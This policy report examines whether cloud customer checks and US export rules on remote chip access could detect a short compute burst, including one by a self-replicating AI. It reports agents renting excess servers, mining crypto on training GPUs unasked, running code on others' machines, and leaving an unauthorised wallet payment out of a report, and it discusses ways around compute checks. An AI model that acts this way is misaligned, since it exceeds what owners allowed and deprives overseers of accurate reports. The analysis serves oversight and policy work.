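The UK AI Security Institute tests the skills an AI model would need to replicate itself, including buying compute from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks needed for financial services. On 11 of these tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded over 60 per cent of the time. Models did best at obtaining money and compute but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep access to them.

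A real attempt at replication would have to complete every stage without being noticed. If a model had a 60 per cent chance at each of four stages, and the stages were independent, it would get through all four only 13 per cent of the time. The AI Security Institute's tests are also simpler than the real tasks. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate in the real world or would try to. In December 2025 the institute had no evidence of models attempting it spontaneously, according to Transformer. The test results are now more than a year old, and models have since improved so much on the institute's cyber tests that the older results are a poor guide to what the newest models can't do.

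### What agents have actually obtained

The clearest case of an agent buying compute happened in May 2026. According to InfoQ (2026), a customer gave an agent full access to an AWS account and a deadline for surveying a hobbyist network that runs mostly on small servers. The agent rented five servers with 48 virtual processors each, along with other services, and then repeated the order several times. The customer noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. The story comes from a network engineer, and the agent rented ordinary processors, not accelerators. It overspent badly, but it was doing its assigned job and had permission to use the account.

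In other cases, agents used machines without paying. *Let It Flow* (2025) presents ROME, an agent built by researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. ROME mined cryptocurrency on GPUs meant for its own training, though nobody had asked it to and its task did not require it, according to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*. The researchers regarded this as a side effect of reinforcement learning, according to Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining*. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents ran code without permission on 41 machines belonging to the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Avcioglu's *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (2026).

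An AI agent inside an AI company may not need to rent compute, because the company's own chips are easier to reach and far more numerous than any it could rent. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR studied OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic and concluded that models at all four could start small unauthorised operations, for example to gain more compute.

In June 2026 an agent running on an OpenAI research model also paid fees from someone else's wallet because it had no tokens, and left this out of its report, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s agent ran out of crypto while completing a task*. The fees were on a test version of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, so the tokens had no real value, and the agent was trying to finish its assigned task, not to acquire compute.

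None of these agents rented machines to run copies of itself, but their owners were often slow to notice what they had done. OpenAI discovered the wallet incident three months later, and the AWS customer learned of the spending only from the charge. A one-day burst could be over before an owner found out in either of these ways.

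## What must cloud providers know about their customers?

American law still does not require cloud providers in general to find out who is renting their AI chips. The strictest rule in force, which dates from 19 November 2026, applies only to data centres outside the United States that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China, Macau and 21 other countries. Several earlier measures would have covered more customers, but their customer checks never took effect.

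| Measure | Who has the duty | What triggers it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13984 (January 2021) | US cloud providers | A foreign customer opens an account | No final rule to carry it out |
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | US cloud providers and their foreign resellers | A foreign customer trains a very large model | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Commerce Department proposal (January 2024) | US cloud providers and their foreign resellers | Either of the above | Apparently neither finalised nor withdrawn |
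| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Operators of very large clusters | Any customer rents enough to train a very large model | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | Exporters of chips and some AI models | Export to almost any country | Never enforced, now rescinded |
| Rule on H200 exports to China (January 2026) | Companies seeking an export licence | A licence application | In force |
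| Remote-access rule (November 2026) | Chip suppliers and data centres abroad | More than 12,000,000 TPP for companies from listed countries | In force |

### From hackers to AI training

Customer checks for cloud companies began as a measure against hacking. Foreign hackers were renting American servers for an attack and giving them up before investigators could trace the attack. In response, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. The order required the Commerce Department to write rules for providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the rental of computing power on which customers run their own software.

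Under those rules, providers would have to verify the identity of foreign customers and record their names, addresses, means of payment, contact details and the internet addresses they connected from. Commerce could also restrict accounts for particular people or countries. The rules would not bind cloud companies until Commerce issued a final version, and by late 2023 it had only asked for public comment.

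President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, extended the idea to AI. It told the Commerce Department to make providers report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could help with hacking. Until the department defined such models, the rule applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on a cluster in one data centre with a theoretical speed of 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second. A cluster that fast needs about 100,000 H100s. At $3 per GPU-hour and 40 per cent utilisation, 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would cost about $210 million, so the reports would have covered only the very largest customers.

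In January 2024 Commerce published a proposed rule to carry out both orders. US providers would have to run a "customer identification program", a term borrowed from banking, for every foreign customer, however small the rental. They would have to identify the real owners of corporate customers, keep the records for two years after the account closed, and certify their procedures to Commerce every year. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have to do the same. Providers would have 15 days to report a large training run.

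The comment period closed in April 2024. In January 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for the training reports. His own 2021 order stayed in place, so Commerce could still require the identity checks. It appears to have neither finalised the proposal nor formally withdrawn it.

California's SB 1047 would have covered American customers as well as foreign ones. It would have applied to operators of clusters with a theoretical speed of at least 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second. If a customer rented enough capacity to train a model that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and cost over $100 million, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer meant to train such a model. The operator would also have had to keep the records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's machines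 promptly.

California's legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. He objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them. The state's later law on advanced AI, SB 53 of 2025, put no such duties on cluster operators.

The AI Diffusion Rule took a different approach and controlled the chips themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued it in January 2025 as BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Exporters would need a licence to send advanced chips to any country, on terms that depended on the destination. There was an exception for small orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per customer per year, or about 1,700 H100s. (TPP, total processing performance, is the measure of chip speed in US export rules.)

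The rule also controlled exports of the weights, or parameters, of some advanced closed models. This could have limited rental indirectly, because a provider that trained such a model for a Chinese customer might have needed a licence to hand it over. But the weight control was never applied, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

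### Why export controls did not reach rented chips

Since October 2022 the US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The main law behind these controls, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the government regulate an item's export, its re-export from one foreign country to another, and its transfer within a foreign country. If a company in Beijing rents a server in Malaysia, the chips do not move. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that export rules therefore did not generally prohibit such rentals, even when the customer could not have bought the chips.

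BIS had long read the law this way. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it treated cloud computing as a service that did not itself fall under export controls. Still, giving a customer remote access to controlled technology, such as restricted technical data, could count as an export, and American staff could need a licence to support certain activities or customers. These rules did not create a general duty for providers to check who was renting.

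In October 2023 BIS tried to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through their foreign offices. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect that November, restricted exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. According to the National Law Review (2026), the rule did not expressly state whether a chip was "for" a Chinese company that only rented time on it. Many in the industry concluded that it was not, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips.

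Chinese companies rented compute abroad on a large scale. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. Chinese customers had already reserved much of the capacity being built in the region, under contracts of five to seven years. At least 11 Chinese entities with links to the state had also sought restricted American technology through foreign clouds.

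BIS found one way to regulate remote users before November 2026, by attaching conditions to chips that it allowed into China. It now decides case by case whether companies can export the H200 and similar or weaker chips to China, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026. It previously refused nearly all such requests. The buyer must have customer checks that keep military users and other banned parties from using the chips remotely.

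The applicant must also give BIS a list of intended rental customers that are located in, or have a parent company in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. If the buyer rents out the chips, it may not pass the weights of a model trained on them to anyone not named in the application without BIS's approval. This rule goes further than an identity check because it restricts what happens to the model after the rental ends.

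The more lenient policy covers only chips exported from the US to users in China or Macau. BIS kept its presumption of refusal for exports to Chinese companies' data centres elsewhere. A Chinese company could therefore have a better chance of a licence for H200s in Shanghai than for the same chips in Singapore, where it could rent them until November.

### How much compute does China rent?

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, estimated that rented chips could increase China's access to advanced AI compute by at least 60 per cent in 2026. Its paper *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* bases this on reports that Chinese companies rent the equivalent of 670,000 H100s. If that is a 60 per cent increase, China would have the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s without renting.

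IAPS took the 670,000 figure from *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post by The Substrate. The post sets two limits using press reports, company announcements and earnings calls. The lower limit counts known rentals by Chinese companies, and the upper limit is all the cloud capacity that could be available for commercial rent. The post concludes that the true figure is probably around 670,000 if the reports are accurate, but stresses that nobody really knows.

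Analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk reached a higher estimate of about 1 million H100-equivalents, which would raise China's access by at least 80 per cent. They used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. The two estimates are close enough to suggest that rented compute is a large part of China's supply. But they support each other less than fully independent estimates would, because both teams probably relied on many of the same public reports.

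The count could be too low, because press reports miss smaller or secret deals, or too high, because they include clusters that providers have announced but not yet built. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't measure the rental properly without a customer-checking scheme that lets it see into cloud companies' operations. The argument was still needed because little had come of the 2024 proposal.

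### The remote-access rule

BIS released its rule in mid-November 2026. The press release (BIS, 2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the limits on chip shipments by renting in third countries. It also says the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is an unusual remark for an agency to make about its own rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the remark suggests that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

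The rule took effect on 19 November as an "interim final" rule, which means that it already applies but BIS may still revise it. BIS is collecting comments until 19 January 2027. The rule is probably the export-control order that Chinese media blamed for the surplus of chips in the American market at the end of November.

Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips are for a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to covered companies. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) lists China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba among these countries. The rule therefore covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore but not a Singaporean company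 with an office in Shanghai.

To calculate a chip's TPP, BIS multiplies its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips. The next table shows the rent for enough chips to exceed the threshold, based on the National Law Review's count and late-November prices.

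| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 | $54,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 758 | $125,000 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | $76,000 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 | $58,000 |

This is a low threshold for commercial AI. It is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer import each year without a licence, and Tencent's 15,000 B200s are 45 times the threshold. In May 2025 BIS had advised exporters to look closely at data centres of more than 10 megawatts. At about 480 GB300 chips per megawatt, 223 B300s use roughly half a megawatt.

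TPP measures speed, so the threshold depends on how many chips customers can use at once, not how long they use them. A Chinese company that rents 800 H100s abroad for a day exceeds the threshold, but one that rents 750 for a year stays below it, even though it gets about 6.6 million GPU-hours, more than twice what DeepSeek reported for training V3. The thresholds in Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047 relied mainly on total FLOP instead.

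Splitting a rental between several buildings doesn't necessarily avoid the rule. BIS adds together the capacity of "linked data centres", which share resources and workloads as a single system, even if the links are only digital. Suppose a provider rents 200 B200s in Singapore and 200 in Malaysia to the same Chinese company. Each group's 7.2 million TPP is within the threshold, but if the sites are linked, their total of 14.4 million exceeds it and the provider needs a licence. Morrison Foerster advises providers with several sites to consider keeping the chips that serve listed-country customers apart from the rest.

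The rule also applies when a Chinese company rents through a foreign reseller that holds the contract, at least if the supplier or data centre knows about the arrangement. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), it also applies when a company that may rent freely uses the chips to train models for a listed-country company or to supply it with models.

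Most export rules apply when goods are shipped, but this one still applies after the chips are installed. If a data centre in Thailand starts renting its existing chips to a Chinese company above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within a foreign country, which needs a licence. This applies whether or not the operator imported the chips itself. American-owned data centres abroad are not exempt, and none of the usual licence exceptions apply. BIS decides each application individually.

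Data centres that were already providing this much compute to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which legal prohibition this licence would lift.

The one exception covers "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content for an online shop or social network. The computing must serve only that purpose, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate new content don't qualify. A Chinese shopping site could rent thousands of chips abroad to rank its products, but it would lose the exception if it also used them to run a chatbot.

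### What suppliers and data centres must check

The rule relies on chip suppliers to investigate the data centres they sell to. According to a summary in the National Law Review (2026), suppliers must obtain records of the checks each foreign data centre runs on its customers, keep them, and be able to show them to BIS. The checks must establish whether people or companies from the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control any of those customers.

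Under export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly likely, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking. If a data centre operator refuses to provide enough information, or can't, BIS presumes that the supplier knows the chips are for a prohibited use. The supplier must resolve the doubt before selling. When no licence is needed, it must still warn the buyer that a later change of use could require one.

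These duties resemble the customer checks proposed in 2024, which would have made American cloud companies identify every foreign customer. The new rule instead reaches foreign data centres mainly through their need for American chips, and the checks are meant to find customers with ties to particular countries. A data centre in Malaysia has to find out whether a customer has a Chinese parent company. It doesn't have to ask an independent customer from Brazil or France what the chips are for, unless something suggests that a company from a listed country is behind the rental.

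The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS considers these countries more likely than most to be used to divert chips to banned buyers. US-headquartered companies are exempt if their suppliers submit monthly reports listing the product, quantity, TPP, destination and users for every shipment. BIS can add more countries to the list. It may also respond with import restrictions if governments tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

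The National Law Review concludes that the rule does not cover computing power rented from data centres inside the United States, because a chip installed in Dallas has not been exported and a "transfer" in export law takes place within a foreign country. A Chinese company could therefore rent 1,000 B200s in Texas without triggering this rule, even though its provider would need a licence to rent them to it in Singapore. American sanctions might still prevent particular customers from doing so.

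BIS also formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. That control would have been the most direct way to stop a customer from renting chips in the US, training a very large model and downloading it abroad.

### Was such rental already unlawful?

BIS claims that some of the rental was illegal all along. It now interprets the October 2023 rule as covering chips exported for a data centre where a company from a listed country remotely uses more than half of the total compute. Because the threshold is a share, a Chinese company that rents 60 of a data centre's 100 GPUs would meet it, but one that rents 10,000 of 100,000 would not.

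BIS has invited companies that broke the rule under this interpretation to report themselves. That could expose suppliers and data centres to penalties for deals they thought were legal at the time.

BIS's reading has some merit. If a developer buys chips for a building that a single Chinese tenant will occupy for years, it is natural to say the chips are "for" the tenant. The October 2023 rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from obtaining chips through other countries, and such a lease gives the tenant nearly everything a purchase would.

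But the text did not mention rental, and BIS's published opinions supported the opposite view. As late as May 2026, the Carnegie Endowment described these arrangements as neither secret nor illegal, and Freshfields still described rental as generally unrestricted in July. BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if it already had that power. The claim looks weak for data centres that serve many customers, and only somewhat stronger for those built around a single customer.

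The new rule faces a related legal problem. WilmerHale questions whether the 2018 act authorises all of it, because Congress has not passed the bill that would extend the act to remote access. BIS seems to have anticipated this objection by tying the licence to the hardware rather than the service. That approach is easier to defend when a supplier ships new chips than when a data centre that has owned its chips for years gives a new customer a password.

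### Bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would settle the question of authority by giving BIS the power to regulate remote access. The House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026 with support from both parties, but the Senate had not passed its own version by the time BIS issued the rule. The act would leave BIS to decide which chips, customers and uses to cover, and would not itself require anyone to check customers.

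The House text covers any foreign person who connects through a network from another location to use an item under US jurisdiction. That wording might let BIS regulate foreigners' use of chips inside the United States, which its November rule does not cover. The customer or provider could be liable for negligence as well as deliberate evasion, depending on how BIS wrote the detailed rules.

The Senate text is narrower. It covers only infrastructure as a service (IaaS), only items on the government's list of controlled goods, and only customers connected with China, Hong Kong, Macau, Russia, Iran or North Korea. IAPS objects that a Chinese company could avoid coverage by doing the same training on the same chips through a managed platform, where the provider runs the machines and the customer supplies only the data and the model design. IAPS recommends adding such platforms to the bill.

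The House text appears to go further and include finished software used over the internet. This could let BIS control who may use American AI models, not just who may rent chips. The government has already restricted foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, through a letter that relied on rules about military intelligence. IAPS thinks clearer powers could improve on such improvised measures if Congress sets careful limits.

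The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill not passed by then lapses. Freshfields suggested in July that the act might become law as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. That bill includes provisions on chips and was still pending in early December. A separate proposal, the Cloud Security Act, dates from June 2026.

### Duties in other countries

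The European Union regulates the company that develops a model, not the one that rents out the chips. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or expecting to. This much computing costs about $21 million at $3 per GPU-hour and 40 per cent utilisation. The act does not require the cloud provider to check whether the developer has notified the Commission.

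UK law also does not appear to require cloud companies to identify everyone who rents a large number of AI chips. The companies must still obey sanctions, which forbid them from serving certain people and organisations.

China has had identity checks for longer. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires companies that provide internet access and several other online services to verify users' real identities. Chinese cloud companies commonly ask for an identity document or a business licence before renting out a server. The checks serve the state's general control of the internet, so they apply to both small and large customers and have no special threshold for AI training.

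Malaysia has started by monitoring the hardware. Since July 2025 it has required companies to notify the government before they export or trans-ship American AI chips. In November 2026 its trade minister announced that data centres would also have to disclose how many GPUs they import and how much power they use, according to The Vanguard USA. These figures would help the government notice missing chips or an unexpectedly large cluster, but would not identify the customers using the chips.

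## Could customer checks and access controls limit a burst?

Customer checks could limit a short burst, but only if the provider finishes them before the chips start running and requires them based on how many chips a customer holds at once. Many proposals base the checks on total computation instead, because they are designed to find people training very large models. Running 2,048 H100s for a day is enough for a large burst of inference, yet it uses less than 2 per cent of the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

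### Egan and Heim's scheme

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government adapt banks' customer checks for compute providers. The government would first set a threshold in total FLOP, high enough to affect only developers of the most advanced models. The paper suggested starting at the amount used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can convert a bill into FLOP without looking at the customer's data. Officials would review the threshold regularly, because better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability.

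A company ordering more than the threshold would have to prove that it exists, name its directors and identify its beneficial owners, the people who control it or own at least 25 per cent. The provider would check these details against government registers, ask in general terms what the compute was for, and find out about any subletting. It would also confirm that each customer was a real legal entity, to stop an AI system from renting machines for itself.

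Some customers add compute gradually, so the provider would keep a running total, with warnings at perhaps 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

The provider would keep records of the large orders it accepted or refused, and report customers who matched the government's high-risk profile. Warning signs might include an owner on a sanctions list, money from an unclear source, or a request for far more compute than leading models need. A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme, penalise providers that broke the rules and, where necessary, order providers to suspend customers.

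The scheme suits large training runs better than short bursts. Egan and Heim expected buyers of this much compute to order in advance and negotiate with a sales team, which would give the provider time for its checks. But a customer can book 2,048 H100s through AWS's prepaid Capacity Blocks, if enough are available, without negotiating a contract. A day on that many costs about $147,000. Egan and Heim also expected most customers to be far below or far above the threshold, and they left inference for later work.

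### What a provider can observe

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) examines how much a provider could learn about a job while leaving the customer's code and data private. It draws on the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviews with six companies. The table summarises the findings.

| Information | What it can show | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
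| Name, address, payment card, internet address | Who the customer claims to be | Often |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | The most computation the customer could have done | Hardly at all |
| Power use, traffic between servers | Whether the job resembles training or inference | Yes, but usually at a cost in efficiency |
| Activity of each chip and its memory | Roughly how much computation the chips did | Yes, but usually at a cost in efficiency |
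| Code and data | What the job is for | Providers don't normally collect this |

The bill is the most reliable of these sources, and a provider can use it alone to count the chips a customer holds. The customer's identity is easier to fake, and Heim and colleagues warn that AI tools may help people forge identity documents.

Training a large model leaves a recognisable pattern. Thousands of chips stay busy at a steady level, exchange data in regular ways and send little traffic to the internet. Researchers have trained software on records of more than 3,000 jobs from a computing centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and it distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95 per cent accuracy. Other researchers have classified jobs from their power consumption alone.

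Those results probably overstate how well the method would work commercially. The researchers ran most of the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and nobody was trying to hide anything. Even a 5 per cent error rate could be too high if each alert went to a regulator. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 large jobs a year and ten of them are dangerous. Software that is wrong 5 per cent of the time would flag about 500 harmless jobs along with nine or ten dangerous ones, so only about 2 per cent of its alerts would be correct.

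Inference is even harder to police, because a provider can recognise it without learning its purpose. A cluster running 25,600 conversations that search software for weaknesses would probably use power and send data in much the same way as one summarising documents. Heim and colleagues concluded that a provider could not check which model a customer was running without seeing the customer's code or data.

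Confidential computing might eventually help. Some chips, including the H100, have a protected area that can let a customer prove a chosen fact about a job without revealing anything else. Before a large rental, a provider could require proof that, for instance, the customer will run only an approved model. As of 2024, nobody had fully tested the technique for this purpose in commercial use.

### A limit on total FLOP or on chips held at once

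A limit on compute can cap the total FLOP used in a job, however long it takes, or a customer's capacity, which is the computing speed available to them at any moment. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which argues that governments should be able to halt large training runs, mentions examples of both: 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for a training run and 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second for a cluster.

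At 40 per cent utilisation, 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours. That costs $21 million at $3 an hour, and finishing in 30 days requires 9,750 chips. Reaching 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in the same 30 days takes ten times as many hours, dollars and chips. The US export rule of November 2026 sets a capacity limit of 12,000,000 TPP, which equals only about 750 H100s. That many chips would need about 13 months to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

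The next table applies the two kinds of limit to five rentals, ignoring the customer's nationality. The FLOP figures assume 40 per cent utilisation.

| Rental of H100s | Total FLOP | Reaches 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP? | TPP held at once | Exceeds 12,000,000 TPP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 for one day | 7 × 10<sup>22</sup> | No | 32 million | Yes |
| 1,540 for nine days | 4.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> | No | 24 million | Yes |
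| 750 for a year | 9.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No, but close | 11.9 million | No, but close |
| 9,750 for 30 days | 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes | 154 million | Yes |
| 97,500 for 30 days | 10<sup>26</sup> | Yes | 1.5 billion | Yes |

The one-day inference burst triggers the capacity limit but falls short of the limit on total FLOP by a factor of more than 100, however the provider counts FLOP. If the chips ran at their top speed all day, they would perform 1.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Generating the 66 billion tokens estimated earlier as this cluster's output for the day, using a 70-billion-parameter model, takes only about 9 × 10<sup>21</sup>. Even if the threshold were 10<sup>25</sup>, neither total would trigger the 50 per cent warning in Egan and Heim's scheme.

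Lowering the limit on total FLOP enough to catch the one-day burst would also catch many small, steady customers. The burst takes about 49,000 GPU-hours, and a customer with a single eight-chip server uses that many in less than nine months.

A capacity limit works only if it is low enough. A limit of 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second would apply only to clusters of about 100,000 H100s or more, almost 50 times the size of the 2,048-H100 burst. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers estimate each customer's rate of computing as well as the total, so that they notice customers computing fast enough to cross a reporting threshold. But if the standard is reaching 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP within 90 days, a customer would need about 3,250 H100s to meet it, and the burst would still go unnoticed. Regulators would have to set a lower rate to catch bursts of this size.

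Low limits also affect harmless work. The IceCube team's 2019 burst came to about 12.2 million TPP, so a general limit of 12 million would have required checks on a physics simulation. A team that spent $4,800 renting 800 H100s for two hours to test its software would also exceed the limit.

A rule could exempt such users by applying only to rentals that also exceed, say, 10,000 chip-hours in a week. The software test would fall below that limit, at 1,600 chip-hours. The 2,048-chip burst would pass it in about five hours, so the provider would need to know the rental's planned length beforehand. The provider knows the length of a prepaid block, but on-demand customers decide when to stop.

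TPP also ignores memory, so the same limit would let a customer with H200s run about twice as many conversations with a 70-billion-parameter model as one with H100s. Al Ramiah and colleagues discuss measures of memory speed and of the connections between chips, but consider them too complex and variable to be the main trigger.

### Which controls act within hours?

| Control | When it acts | Effect on a one-day burst |
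|---|---|---|
| Identity and ownership checks | Before the sale | Can stop or deter it |
| Quotas and waiting periods | As the customer adds chips | Can shrink or delay it |
| Automatic monitoring | During use | Can cut it short if someone responds within hours |
| Suspension of the account | During use or afterwards | Can cut it short or prevent another |
| Records and reports | Afterwards | Can help investigators find the customer |

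An identity check can stop a person on a sanctions list, but it reveals little about what other customers intend. A small group with a real company and no criminal record would probably pass. The check still makes the group easier to trace, which may deter people who fear prosecution, though it is a weaker deterrent to a hostile state.

Identity checks may help limit bursts mainly by making quotas harder to avoid. Existing quotas seem to be aimed at unpaid bills, and AWS exempts prepaid blocks from its on-demand quotas. A quota meant to prevent misuse would have to apply to prepaid customers too. It would also have to count all of a verified owner's accounts together, since anyone could otherwise avoid it by opening more accounts.

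Suppose a provider lets a new customer hold 64 chips for the first three days and then doubles the limit every three days. The customer would reach 2,048 chips after 15 days, and would need just over ten days to do the work that 2,048 chips could do in one day. If defenders need three weeks to repair a weakness, the work would take almost half of that time under this quota. Someone who planned ahead could build up a large quota before needing it, unless the provider reduced unused quotas.

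A waiting period on each large order would be harder to prepare for. Heim and colleagues suggest slowing a customer's access until the necessary approvals arrive, much as a bank may hold a payment for review. A three-day wait would barely affect a team that books its chips weeks ahead, but it would hurt a company with a sudden surge in users, as Animoto had. The provider could approve such companies in advance, though this would make their accounts more attractive to thieves. A wait also achieves little unless someone uses the time to examine the order.

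Providers can monitor quickly if they only need to count chips, because they assign the chips themselves. They can also switch off machines quickly, as AWS does when it takes back interruptible ones. Deciding whether to act takes longer. If a provider spends six hours investigating an alert, a quarter of a 24-hour burst is already complete. An automatic cut-off would avoid the delay, but a false alarm could stop an honest customer's training run.

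Reports come too late to stop a burst. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have given providers 15 days to report a large training run, so a one-day run could end two weeks before officials heard of it. The provider could close the account, but the customer would already have copied the finished model or the results. Reports are more useful against someone who needs several bursts.

### Getting round the checks

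Providers' existing knowledge of their customers has not always been enough. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used A100 and H100 chips remotely through AWS. The case became known only when Reuters journalists read Chinese procurement documents. American law did not require AWS to report such customers, so the case is better evidence that a reporting duty was missing than that customer checks failed.

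A formal duty would give customers an incentive to evade it. When US law required banks to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, some customers began splitting larger sums into smaller ones, a practice known as structuring. Cloud customers could likewise divide an order among several providers and stay below the limit at each.

Heim and colleagues make a good case that developers would struggle to avoid a compute threshold by splitting the largest training runs across providers. A new generation of models typically needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is just above what current models used, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep each share below it, and few companies can supply a share that large. Splitting a run also makes training less efficient, although methods designed for distant sites have reduced that loss of efficiency.

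This reply doesn't work for a small inference burst. The combined TPP of the 2,048 H100s is less than three times the 12,000,000 limit, and copies of a model can run in different places without communicating, so a customer could split the order among three providers and stay under the limit at each. To detect this, providers would have to compare their customers. Egan and Heim point to private set intersection, which lets two companies find the names that appear on both their lists without revealing the others. American competition law might restrict such sharing, but the authorities have accepted similar exchanges about cyber threats. Providers would have to compare customers before supplying the chips to limit a burst.

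Comparing names also fails if a customer uses several companies. The US Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, has had trouble with shell companies that hide who is behind them. Ownership checks are the natural response, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the November export rule already looks past the direct customer. Resellers make these checks harder because the chips' owner may have no direct contact with the user. The reseller is better placed to make the checks, and the owner could require them in its contract.

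Ownership checks offer little protection against stolen accounts, because the verified customer is real. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) reports that in the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, hackers linked to Russia entered government networks partly by hijacking cloud services that Microsoft managed. The attack shows that capable intruders can take over legitimate access to a cloud, although these hackers were not after computing power. An account's owner may also be slow to notice unusual spending, as was the AWS customer whose agent rented too many servers.

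Quotas are probably the best protection against stolen accounts, because they limit what a thief can rent with an ordinary account. A provider could also ask a second person at the customer's company to confirm an unusually large order. For companies preparing for possible controls on remote access, Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) suggests screening users by location and internet address, managing who has access, and logging their activity. These measures would help expose stolen accounts as well as banned customers.

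Providers in other countries are a larger gap, and Chinese companies have already rented from them to use chips they can't buy. Most of those companies wanted long leases, but someone who wants a one-day burst only has to find a foreign provider with enough available chips.

The strongest reply is that most providers depend on American chips. Heim and colleagues describe a "club approach", in which countries can get the most advanced chips only if they oversee their cloud companies. The November rule applies similar pressure to individual data centres, because suppliers can't safely sell to one that refuses to explain how it checks its customers. The pressure is weaker on an owner who doesn't plan to buy more chips.

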